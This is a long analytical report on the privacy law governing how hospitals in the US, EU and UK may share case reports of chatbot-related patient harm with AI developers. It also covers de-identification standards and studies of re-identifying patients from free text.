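This route won't work for the bromide case. OpenAI was not acting for the hospital when ChatGPT answered the man at home, and a separate contract between the hospital and OpenAI for its products wouldn't change that. The hospital could perhaps hire OpenAI to investigate the incident as part of the hospital's own patient-safety work. But OpenAI would then hold the record as a contractor and would have little freedom to use it to change ChatGPT, which is the reason for sending it.

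### Other routes to the developer

Authorisation is the safest way to report harm from a consumer chatbot. The patient signs a form that names the hospital and the developer, describes the information and states the purpose. He can identify his ChatGPT account at the same time. The hospital generally can't make treatment depend on his signature. The man with bromism had recovered by the time he left hospital, so his doctors could have asked him to sign. Someone who is still psychotic may be unable to give a valid authorisation, and a patient who dies can't give one, although a legal representative may be able to sign. Reports made this way will probably miss many of the most severe injuries. With the scribe, authorisation would work but add little to the contract, unless the supplier wants to use the recording for its own purposes.

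A hospital can also report to a public health authority. According to HHS, these include state and local health departments, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the FDA, and anyone working under contract with a public health agency. The hospital could report either case to a health department with legal authority to collect reports of injuries. That department could ask other hospitals about similar cases and tell the developer what it found without naming the patients. Without any change to HIPAA, it could also hire a university or nonprofit to collect the reports. The contractor would then be a trusted intermediary, a body that receives confidential reports and passes on only what the recipient may see. Sending an uncertain case to the FDA may also be safer than sending it to the company, though the agency might not act on a report about a product it doesn't regulate.

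The serious-threat exception is much narrower. By the time doctors diagnosed bromism, the man was no longer eating sodium bromide. To disclose his information so that OpenAI could search for other people following similar advice, the hospital would have needed to believe that the threat to them was imminent and that the disclosure was necessary. A warning without his details would probably have worked as well. The exception fits better when a patient describes a particular person who is planning suicide with a chatbot's help, though the police or that person's family may be able to act sooner. In the scribe case, the hospital can protect its own patients by switching the product off.

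A limited data set can keep exact dates, which would be useful in the bromide case. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* lists what the hospital must remove, including account numbers and web addresses, so the data set could not include a link to the conversation. The recipient must also agree not to identify anyone, so OpenAI could use the data to write a test about replacing chloride but could not look up the man's conversation. Even a search for other users who had asked the same question might turn up his. The rule doesn't require a recipient doing public health work to be a government authority, but it doesn't specify whether a company repairing its own product qualifies. For the scribe, the hospital could send the supplier a limited data set of errors, with dates, for analysis.

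De-identified data can go to anyone, but the legal standard depends partly on who receives them. A hospital can de-identify data by removing 18 kinds of identifier, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify the patient. Alternatively, an expert can certify that there is very little risk that an anticipated recipient could identify the patient by combining the data with other reasonably available information. If the recipient is OpenAI, that information includes the chats. A hospital that sends OpenAI a report so that it can find the original conversation could hardly claim it didn't know the report identifies someone. The scribe's mistake is far easier to share, because the hospital can report that the model transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty" without describing a patient.

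The rule also lets an ethics board waive authorisation for research if the privacy risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. A university could request a waiver to link hospital records with chat logs. If a study concerns only people who have died, the researcher can instead assure the hospital that the information is necessary and will be used solely for research on the dead, which could be useful for studying suicides. But HIPAA defines research as work meant to produce generalisable knowledge, so a company fixing one fault would not normally qualify.

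Developers can also obtain hospital records through lawsuits. A hospital may hand over records in response to a subpoena if, for example, the party requesting them has sought a protective order. The order must prohibit using the records outside the case and require that they be returned or destroyed afterwards. OpenAI's engineers therefore could not use a plaintiff's medical history to fix the model, even if the company's lawyers had read all of it.

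### How much to send, and whether the developer can pay

For most of these routes, HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule limits what the hospital can send to what the purpose reasonably requires. The hospital can't send an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify it. It can follow a standard protocol for regular reports but must review any other disclosure individually. J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* reproduces the exceptions, which include disclosures that a patient authorises and disclosures that another law requires. When a patient signs an authorisation, its wording is therefore the main limit on what the developer gets.

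A hospital can usually accept a public health official's assurance that a request covers only the minimum necessary information. It cannot rely on the same assurance from a consumer chatbot's developer, so if OpenAI asked for a patient's full psychiatric history, the hospital would have to decide for itself how much was necessary. The scribe's supplier needs the audio and the mistaken text. It may also need to know that the error caused an overdose, to judge the urgency, but it has no obvious need for the patient's other diagnoses.

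HIPAA also generally bars a hospital from giving a company protected health information in return for money or other benefits unless the patient has signed an authorisation that discloses the payment. Free access to a model would probably count as a benefit. UT Dallas' *Sale of Protected Health Information*, a university clinic's policy, lists the main exceptions, including public health disclosures, research disclosures where the fee covers only the cost of preparing and sending the data, and payments to business associates for their services. Since the FDA route is among the rule's public health provisions, a device maker could pay a hospital for its adverse-event reports. Payment from the developer of a chatbot that isn't a device would not qualify for this exception, at least for identifiable reports sent to the company itself. States can add their own limits, as Texas has in *Sale of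 Protected Health Information Prohibited; Exceptions*, a section of its Health & Safety Code.

### Psychotherapy notes and addiction treatment records

Some of the most useful evidence about chatbots is likely to come from therapy. HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which are a mental health professional's notes on a counselling conversation, kept separate from the rest of the record. The definition excludes medication, diagnosis, symptoms and treatment plans, so most notes on a psychiatric ward don't qualify. The hospital usually needs the patient's separate authorisation to share notes that do. The serious-threat exception applies to psychotherapy notes, but the FDA route doesn't. If a patient told her therapist what a chatbot had said and the therapist recorded it only in psychotherapy notes, the hospital could not send those notes to a device maker without her authorisation.

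A separate federal privacy rule, 42 CFR Part 2, covers records that identify patients of federally assisted programmes for substance-use disorders. These programmes generally need the patient's written consent to disclose such records. The rule usually doesn't cover a mention of drug use in an ordinary emergency department record. A general emergency department's record of a US patient with a history like the London man's would probably come under HIPAA alone, but an addiction clinic's record of the same drug use could come under Part 2.

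Part 2 also has an exception for dangerous products, but it is much narrower than HIPAA's. A programme may give identifying information to FDA medical staff who believe that an error in making, labelling or selling a product threatens someone's health. The staff may use the information only to warn patients or their doctors, and the programme can't send it directly to the manufacturer. A programme can report de-identified information to a public health authority. It can also use a scribe if the supplier agrees in writing to comply with Part 2.

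### Protection after the developer receives the data

HIPAA applies to the AI scribe's supplier while the supplier holds the hospital's data as a business associate. It generally doesn't apply to OpenAI when a patient authorises a disclosure about his private use of ChatGPT, or to a device maker that receives an adverse-event report. In those two cases, other laws provide most of the protection.

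The broadest of these laws is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it against BetterHelp, an online counselling company that had promised to keep users' health information private and then shared it with advertisers. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. If a developer publicly promises to use hospital reports only for safety and then uses them for advertising, the FTC could bring a similar case. The FTC may have more difficulty if the developer never made such a promise. Patients can't sue under the Act themselves.

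State laws can be stronger, but they vary. Washington's My Health My Data Act generally requires consent to collect or share consumer health data beyond what is needed for a service the consumer requested, and it lets individuals sue. It exempts protected health information under HIPAA and information that companies use only for the public health activities in section 164.512. A device maker that received a report by the FDA route and then trained a product on it might lose the public health exemption. Texas defines "covered entity" more broadly than HIPAA, including people who come into possession of protected health information, so its limits on paid disclosure could bind an AI developer as well as a hospital.

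A contract can fill some of the remaining gaps. HIPAA requires one when the developer is a business associate or receives a limited data set, but not when the hospital sends a report by the FDA route or with the patient's authorisation. The hospital can still ask the developer to agree in writing not to train on the report or attach it to the patient's account. It should also ask for notice if anyone demands the report in a lawsuit, because HIPAA's conditions on answering subpoenas protect the hospital's copy but not the developer's.

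## What European and UK law allows a hospital to send

HIPAA often stops applying once a report leaves the hospital, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) usually covers the developer too. The hospital therefore needs a legal basis under Article 6, meaning a specific rule that permits the use of personal data, to disclose the report, and the developer needs one to receive and use it. Because the report describes someone's health, each also needs an exception under Article 9, which otherwise prohibits the use of health data.

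Article 6 is usually easier to satisfy than Article 9. A private hospital or a developer can rely on its legitimate interests if the patient's rights don't outweigh them, and repairing a model that gives dangerous advice is a strong interest. A public hospital can't use this basis for its official tasks, so it needs a public-interest task laid down in EU or national law. Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests, so a developer with an excellent reason to see a case report may still have no right to receive it.

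### Consent, public health and research

Any company can rely on explicit consent, which can meet both requirements. Consent generally needs no further national law, although countries may add their own conditions for health data. The patient must know who will receive the report and why, and must be free to refuse. It is doubtful that a patient detained by the hospital, like the London patient, is free to do so. Patients can also withdraw consent later. The developer would then have to stop using the report, but wouldn't have to undo a repair it had already made. The GDPR doesn't protect dead people's data, but member states can, and Denmark does for ten years after death.

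Article 9 also has an exception for public health, which includes ensuring high standards of quality and safety in health care, medicines and medical devices. It applies only if EU or national law provides for the use of the data and protects patients, for example through professional secrecy. Device makers can rely on laws that require them to investigate injuries, but developers of general-purpose chatbots have no obvious equivalent. The EU AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents, but it doesn't authorise hospitals to send patients' records to developers. A country that wanted hospitals to report chatbot injuries directly to developers would probably have to pass a law.

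The exception for scientific research also depends on EU or national law, and it requires safeguards. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains what counts as research in a consultation draft, EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). It presumes that work is research if it meets six tests:

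- It follows a systematic method.
- It meets the ethical standards of its field.
- Its results can be checked and are open to others.
- Qualified researchers work independently.
- It aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing.
- It could produce new knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

A company can pass these tests and still profit from the results. One of the draft's examples of a pass is an AI start-up that studies bias in generative models with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. A retailer that analyses its customers to improve its marketing fails. A developer that used hospital reports to patch its model and published nothing would fall between the two, because its purpose is safety but it would lack the openness and independence that the EDPB looks for. A joint study with a hospital would have a much better chance of passing.

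Research that passes the tests still needs a law that permits its use of health data. If there is none, the researchers can ask for explicit consent. Under the draft, they should also use anonymous or pseudonymised data where that is enough, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary.

### What Danish law allowed

The Danish search of psychiatric notes shows how national law can permit a study without allowing researchers to send its data elsewhere. The region's legal office approved the project and waived patient consent under section 46(2) of the Danish Health Care Act, so the team could search the notes without contacting any patients. This provision lets researchers obtain records for a specific project of considerable public interest that doesn't need approval from an ethics committee. Denmark doesn't require that approval for studies based solely on health records.

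Danish restrictions that protect patients' privacy prevented the researchers from sharing the data or describing the exact symptoms of the 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed potentially harmful. OpenAI can learn from the published article that delusions were the main problem in 11 of these cases, but not what a chatbot told any of the patients.

A request from OpenAI for the notes would face further obstacles. Denmark's Data Protection Act allows such research data to be used later only for science or statistics, which probably rules out using it for routine product fixes. Researchers would also need the data protection authority's permission to disclose the data for use outside the GDPR's territory. The Danish team could more easily study the notes and write test conversations that don't describe any real patient. The patient's own clinicians could still ask for consent to share a particular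 case.

### Whether a coded report is personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. If a report with a code in place of the patient's name were not personal data for the developer, the developer would not need a legal basis or an exception under the GDPR to use it.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on this question in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the failed bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

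The court's press release, Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains three findings:

- A comment that expresses someone's opinion relates to that person, without further analysis of its content or purpose.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. They may not be personal for a recipient that is effectively unable to identify the people concerned.
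- The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that that regulation's definitions match those in the GDPR, so the ruling matters for hospitals and companies too.

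Unlike a recipient that has only coded comments, a chatbot developer may hold the patient's conversations under his own account. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another consultation draft, explains that identifying someone means distinguishing him from others so that he can be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. If OpenAI still had the bromide patient's conversation and could match the hospital's report to it, the report would be personal data for OpenAI even if the hospital never shared its code. The report might be anonymous if OpenAI had deleted the conversation, but the hospital can't easily check whether it did.

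A developer's promise not to try to identify the patient would not solve this. The EDPB treats contractual bans only as support for technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore them, and it warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation to identify people. It gives more weight to a ban in legislation, unless there is evidence that the recipient is likely to break it. A law against matching reports to accounts could therefore carry more weight than a contract, but it would also stop the developer from finding the faulty conversation.

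The draft's example of a recipient with a separate perspective is an independent institute that receives hospital records for research. The records may be anonymous for the institute even though the hospital knows who the patients are. But if the institute is likely to pass the records to a developer that might identify someone, they become personal data for the institute as well. This matters for any university or charity that offers to collect chatbot cases.

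A contractor working on the hospital's instructions can't use this argument. The EDPB would judge the data from the hospital's perspective, so the supplier of an ambient scribe would be handling personal data even if the data contained no names. The supplier can investigate a transcription error for the hospital under their contract and the hospital's legal basis. If it uses the recording to improve the product for other customers, it generally needs its own legal basis and its own exception.

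The hospital's duties continue even if the report is anonymous to the recipient. Under the court's reasoning, the hospital should tell patients about recipients such as AI developers. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* adds that anonymising health data for a new purpose itself requires a legal basis and an Article 9 exception.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the wording quoted by National Law Review, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The regulators (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said went beyond the court's case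 law and would weaken protection.

The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and negotiations could not begin until it did, so the existing definition still applies.

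The Commission's version would have changed little for a developer with a matching chat log, because that developer can identify the patient. It would have helped an intermediary that passes coded reports to such a developer but can't identify anyone itself.

The package would also put a definition of scientific research into the GDPR for the first time, as Wyber (2026) notes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*. This may matter more to developers, because a broad definition could make it easier for a company to present safety work on its own model as research. The company would still need an exception to use health data.

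### The European Health Data Space

The EU is also building a system through which researchers and public bodies can use health records without asking each patient for consent. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets the rules for this system, the European Health Data Space. Each country has until 26 March 2027 to name at least one health data access body, which decides who may use the records.

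The regulation entered into force in March 2025. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) lists start dates in 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2035. Access to ordinary hospital records for research and other secondary uses begins in March 2029. Some other data, including genetic and clinical trial data, follow in 2031. The 2035 date is for participation by countries outside the EU.

An applicant that wants to study individual records must obtain a data permit. The access body then gathers the records from hospitals, anonymises or pseudonymises them, and lets the applicant analyse them in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which the applicant can download only non-personal results. Patients can opt out without giving a reason and change their minds later. National law may override an opt-out for certain public-interest uses.

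| Permitted purpose | Who may apply | Possible use for chatbot harm |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, including patient safety | Public bodies, which may use contractors | A health agency looks for poisonings linked to chatbot advice |
| Policymaking, regulation and official statistics | Public bodies, which may use contractors | A regulator compares injuries across hospitals |
| Scientific research related to health or care | Public or private applicants | A developer and a university test whether a model gives unsafe medical advice |
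| Improving treatment and the delivery of care | Public or private applicants | A hospital network studies how to treat patients whose delusions involve a chatbot |
| Teaching in health or care | Public or private applicants | A medical school teaches clinicians to recognise such cases |

A public agency could fairly easily investigate harm from a general-purpose model. A developer would probably have to use the research purpose, which expressly includes testing and evaluating AI systems and doesn't limit them to medical devices. The research must contribute to public health or to safe, high-quality care, and it must aim to benefit people such as patients. A study of whether ChatGPT's advice leads to poisonings seems to qualify, even though ChatGPT is not sold as a health product. An access body might still refuse a company whose real aim was to improve a general product. The non-binding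 *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (2026), from TEHDAS2, a European project preparing for the new system, advises these bodies on permitted and prohibited purposes.

The system is much less suitable for tracing one faulty conversation. The regulation forbids users of the data to re-identify patients, so a developer could not match a hospital record to an account. It also prohibits using the data for advertising, insurance discrimination, or decisions that significantly harm people. The last prohibition might cover closing someone's account because of a psychiatric diagnosis.

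Access bodies must publish applications, permits and refusals, and a developer facing lawsuits may not want to reveal that it is investigating a particular injury. But the regulation also gives researchers a way to help patients without learning their names. Researchers who find something significant about a person's health can tell the access body, which informs the hospital. The hospital can then contact the patient or the patient's doctor under national rules.

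The new system might eventually cover chat logs as well as hospital records. Its list of health data includes data from wellness applications, and a chatbot sold for emotional support could count as one. ChatGPT seems less likely to count, even though people ask it about their health.

### The UK's duty of confidentiality

The UK kept the GDPR's two requirements after leaving the EU. A hospital there must also respect the common-law duty of confidentiality, even when it has a valid legal basis for using the data. To disclose patient information, it normally needs the patient's consent, a law that requires or permits disclosure, or a public interest strong enough to outweigh confidentiality.

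In England and Wales, section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows the duty of confidentiality to be set aside for medical purposes, including medical research, when asking for consent is impracticable and anonymous data would not be enough. The Health Research Authority decides research applications with advice from an independent Confidentiality Advisory Group. The Authority's approval lets a hospital share records but doesn't require it to, and data protection law still applies. A university that wanted to link thousands of records to chat logs might have a good case, but OpenAI would have a weak one if it wanted a single patient's notes and his doctors could ask for his consent.

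For larger studies, the NHS increasingly gives approved researchers access to records inside secure research environments instead of sending them copies. A developer could take part in such a study without receiving the patients' notes.

The SRB ruling doesn't bind UK courts, though they may take it into account. Under section 171 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, it is generally a criminal offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for de-identifying them. A developer that received a de-identified report from a London hospital would therefore need the hospital's consent, or a defence under the Act, before using it to find the patient's account.

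### Sending reports to the United States

Many of the largest developers are American, and the GDPR adds conditions when personal data leave Europe. In 2023 the Commission approved the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which allows transfers to US companies that certify that they follow its rules. An EU court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. The UK has an extension to the framework. A hospital should check the framework's current status and whether the developer's certification covers the report.

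Without the framework, the hospital can use standard contractual clauses approved by the Commission, or the UK equivalents, after checking whether US law would undermine the protection they give. Certification may become another option. Ísland.is' *Guidelines on data processing for scientific research* (2026) reports that the EDPB has adopted an opinion on a European data protection seal intended as a tool for transfers. For an occasional report, the hospital can also rely on the patient's explicit consent to the transfer, given after the patient has learned of its risks.

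These arrangements cover only the transfer abroad. The hospital still needs its legal basis, its exception for health data and, in the UK, a way to meet its duty of confidentiality. Sending the report to a developer's Irish subsidiary doesn't avoid the transfer rules if engineers at its US parent can open the file from California.

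## Removing identifiers from case reports and how far it protects patients

If a hospital can't get a patient's permission to send a case report, it may try to remove everything that identifies the patient and send the rest, since HIPAA doesn't restrict de-identified data. How well this protects the patient depends on what the report still contains and who receives it.

### The two US standards

Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers and full-face photographs. The hospital removes any location more specific than the state, although it can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It cuts dates down to the year and records any age over 89 as 90 or older. The last item on the list is any other unique number, characteristic or code.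 The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

HHS gives examples of hospitals that would fail this last test. One discloses that a patient is a former president of the state university. Another describes an unusually large multiple birth that it knows the press has covered. A third has been told that the recipient has a way to identify the patients. Just reading studies about re-identification doesn't count as actual knowledge, because HHS doesn't expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills.

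Expert Determination relies on judgement instead of a list. Someone with statistical expertise must document why the expected recipient would have only a very small chance of identifying a patient. HHS sets no numerical limit for "very small". Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because technology and the available data change. If the other details were vague enough, an expert could let the hospital keep the month of an injury, which Safe Harbor never allows.

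According to HHS, to identify someone a recipient needs details that set the patient apart, another source that connects those details to a name, and a way to link the two. A series of blood pressure readings may be unique, but few outsiders have a named list of readings to compare it with. Birth dates are riskier because they appear in public registers.

### k-anonymity in a table of five patients

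One measure of privacy is k-anonymity, which requires each record to match at least k − 1 others on every detail that a recipient could use to identify someone. To make records match, a hospital might group its patients' ages and leave out their sex.

| Patient | Age and sex in the hospital's file | Age released | District released | Harm after using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22, woman | 20–39 | North | Mania |
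| 2 | 31, man | 20–39 | North | Untreated blood clot |
| 3 | 58, man | 40–69 | South | Psychosis |
| 4 | 61, woman | 40–69 | South | Psychosis |
| 5 | 66, man | 40–69 | South | Psychosis |

The smallest group has two patients, so k is 2. Suppose a neighbour knows that a 61-year-old woman from the southern district is in the table. He can't tell which of three rows is hers, but all three patients had psychosis, so he learns her diagnosis. If he looked for the 22-year-old, he would be left with two possible diagnoses.

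A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires each group to contain several different diagnoses. The hospital could meet it here only by merging all five patients into one group, and the table would then no longer show any connection between age and type of harm. The neighbour would still learn that the woman had come to harm after using a chatbot, because everyone in the table had.

### Why rare harm is hard to hide

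k-anonymity requires other patients with similar details, and someone with a rare injury may not have any. To put the man with bromism in a group, his hospital might have to describe his illness only as poisoning, which would leave out the fact that a developer most needs.

News coverage makes it easier to identify patients from records that don't name them. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of hospital discharge data from Washington State. The data included the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no names or addresses. Using news reports about 81 named patients, the study's researchers found unique matches in the data for 35.

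A lawsuit can reveal even more, because it may name the patient and describe the chatbot's advice. If a hospital reported that a Florida man had a massive pulmonary embolism the day after GPT‑4o told him to limit his movement, anyone who had read about Scott Winters's lawsuit could guess that he was the patient. They would then learn whatever else the hospital had included in the report.

Small personal details can also be enough to identify a patient. A review by Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, gives the examples of living on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift and leaving prison on a particular date. Such details are more likely to appear in free text than in coded fields.

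### How often researchers have re-identified patients

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, trace the Safe Harbor rules partly to the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who used public records to find the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a dataset without names. Sweeney also estimated that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex was unique for 87% of Americans. HHS uses a more cautious figure of over 50%, and estimates that coarser details (birth year, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code) are unique for only about 0.04%.

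Ford and colleagues cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. Researchers carried out most of them to show that re-identification was possible. Only one involved data that met a recognised de-identification standard, and that attack identified about 13 people in every 100,000. These findings are reassuring about ordinary tables of health data, but they are weak evidence about free text or what current language models can do.

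Jiang and colleagues tested whether patients could be re-identified from free text, using 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital. After removing identifiers with a standard tool, they trained a small language model to guess each patient's sex, neighbourhood, local income level and insurance type, and the note's month and year. They then looked for patients who matched the guesses. The highest chance of picking the right patient was 0.34%, about 37 times the chance from guessing the most common values. They assumed that the attacker had a database of all the patients, which few outsiders would have.

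Removing identifiers did little to hide where patients lived. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a model scored 82.8 at predicting a patient's neighbourhood from the original notes, 78.4 from the de-identified notes, and 58.6 from the diagnosis alone.

Morris (2024), in *DIRI*, reports a much higher rate at another New York institution, Weill Cornell Medicine. A language model matched 9% of notes to the right patient even after the best of three tools had masked all the personal details it found. The two studies used different methods, so the gap between 0.34% and 9% doesn't show that the risk is rising or falling. Both rates are averages, and a patient with a rare injury would probably be easier to identify than most.

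### Identifiers in free text

Safe Harbor applies to free text as well as coded fields, so the hospital has to find every name, date and place in the narrative. Researchers judge software that finds and removes identifiers by its recall, which is the share of identifiers it finds, and its precision, which is the share of removed items that were identifiers.

*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine systems on 3,650 records from a group of NHS hospitals. The best, a Microsoft service, had a recall of 95.0%, compared with 98.6% for clinicians. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a system that combines several methods on one computer, so no text has to leave the hospital. The most thorough version found 98.9% of identifiers in nursing notes and 95.3%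 in discharge summaries, but nearly half of what it removed from the nursing notes was ordinary text. A more selective version found 96.5% of the identifiers in those notes and made far fewer unnecessary deletions.

Palacios and colleagues tested 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas that contained 5,322 identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best balance of recall and precision, found 96% of the identifiers and missed 211. Two tools built for this task found 76% and 80%, though one normally uses a list of the patient's real details, which the test withheld. Many of Claude's misses were local terms such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. When the researchers told it to look for such terms, it found 48 of the 61 it had missed. The models also removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and confirmed that all were identifying,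 so the human annotations were incomplete.

A tool with a low miss rate can still leave identifiers in many notes, because each note contains so many. If a tool misses each identifier with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a note with n identifiers still contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% miss rate, that is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, for a note with 20 identifiers, and about 41% for one with 53, the average in the Texas notes. In practice a tool's mistakes tend to cluster, so fewer notes would still contain identifiers, but some would contain several.

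An identifier left in a report doesn't always reveal the patient. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024) tested software on reports to the Yellow Card scheme, which collects suspected side effects of medicines in the UK. Yellow Card reports are probably the closest equivalent to chatbot case reports. Of 5,042 narratives, only 71 contained a name, and the software left at least part of a name in 13 of those. An expert judged that one of the 13 could identify someone directly and that two others could in combination with other details. The rest were mostly initials or fragments.

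Some hospitals replace real names with invented ones instead of blanks, so that if the software misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones. This works well for large research collections but gives little protection against a developer that can recognise the conversation without a name.

Software that removes identifiers can also damage the evidence in a case report. In Kuo and colleagues' test, some smaller language models deleted diagnoses, and one invented an injury from a month earlier. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) also warns that de-identification can change clinically relevant facts. In a chatbot case, a reviewer might think an invented injury, rather than the chatbot, might have caused the harm. A hospital that sends only a few case reports can avoid most of these problems by having a clinician check each one.

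### Language models that identify people from ordinary text

Older methods of re-identification mostly needed data in tables. For example, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles using only a handful of films. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could re-identify people from ordinary writing.

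Researchers removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An AI agent with web access correctly named 226 (67%) and gave the wrong name for 25. In a larger test, the researchers used language models to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99% of its answers were correct, the system found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for a version of the Netflix method.

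Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most, since people who link to their own LinkedIn pages may not care much about anonymity. The agent did less well with partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists described how they use AI. It correctly named nine of 33 scientists, as far as the researchers could tell from checking by hand. An earlier study, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), identified six people from 24 of these interviews. Most patients would be harder to find this way, because they haven't published papers about what they discuss with a chatbot.

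The amount of text also matters. The models tried to match two sets of posts by the same Reddit user, based on the films discussed. They succeeded for 3.1% of users whose two sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those with at least ten in common. A one-page case report contains far fewer clues than years of posts, but a rare injury is a much stronger clue than a film. The risk is greatest for patients who have described the same events online or to a reporter.

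Evidence from chatbot conversations is more limited. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes a test on 30 ChatGPT conversations in which researchers had masked the explicit identifiers. An AI agent correctly named one person, which the researchers could confirm because the logs came from a group of no more than 12 users. For most of the other conversations, the agent only narrowed the possibilities to a broad group.

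Incorrect guesses can also do harm. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages. Redaction removed what users said about themselves, but a model still made guesses about them and misidentified half of the women as men. If someone used such guesses to identify a patient, they might attach a psychiatric diagnosis to the wrong person.

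### Quoted conversations and the developer's logs

A quotation can identify someone even after the hospital has removed every name. *Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) examined research articles about Twitter posts. It found that 72% quoted at least one post, and that searching for the quoted words led to the person who wrote them 84% of the time.

Anyone can search public posts, but usually only the developer can search private chats, so a passage from a private chat may be anonymous to a journalist but not to OpenAI.

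US investigators have already tried to identify a ChatGPT user from their prompts. Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre on internet law, describes the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for user data. An unknown suspect in a child exploitation case had told an undercover agent about specific ChatGPT prompts and replies. *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the warrant as requiring OpenAI to search for the user from those prompts. By contrast, when the FBI served a warrant on xAI, it already knew whose account it wanted (Stanford CIS, 2026). The OpenAI warrant suggests investigators thought a few prompts might be enough to find an account, but it doesn't show that the search worked.

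A developer may find a patient's account more easily from a quoted chat than from ordinary identifiers. OpenAI tells lawyers seeking user data in civil cases that it may be unable to find an account from a name, address, phone number or IP address alone. A report stripped of identifiers under Safe Harbor could therefore still contain a quotation that lets OpenAI find the account.

A search for a quotation may fail because the patient has deleted the conversation, and a short question about replacing chloride might match many users. If the quotation is in a less common language, fewer users could have written it. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) left non-English conversations out of one of its tests because there were so few that the language alone could identify the users. ChatGPT has far more users than that dataset, but a quotation in Danish would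 still rule out most of them.

### Ways to disguise a conversation

Hospitals can try to make a conversation harder to find by changing how they describe it. The table applies four methods to the case of the London patient, whom ChatGPT discouraged from taking olanzapine.

| Method | The London case in that form | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The model discouraged a man with mania from taking a prescribed antipsychotic | The wording that led to the advice |
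| Coarser dates | The same events with only the year, and days counted from first use | The likely version of the model, if the report doesn't name it |
| Structured fields | Product: ChatGPT. Harm: mania, refused treatment. Outcome: detained | How the conversation developed and how the advice fitted into it |
| Synthetic reconstruction | An invented woman with mania asks about a different antipsychotic | Proof that the test matches what happened |

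Paraphrasing a conversation prevents people from finding it by searching for its exact words, but *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* points out that timing and real-world events can help them locate a source. A developer can also search by meaning, and a conversation about refusing olanzapine during a manic episode is unusual however the hospital words it. Paraphrasing also makes the fault harder to reproduce. A clinician might treat "What can replace chloride?" and "What can I eat instead of salt?" as the same question, but a model could answer them very differently.

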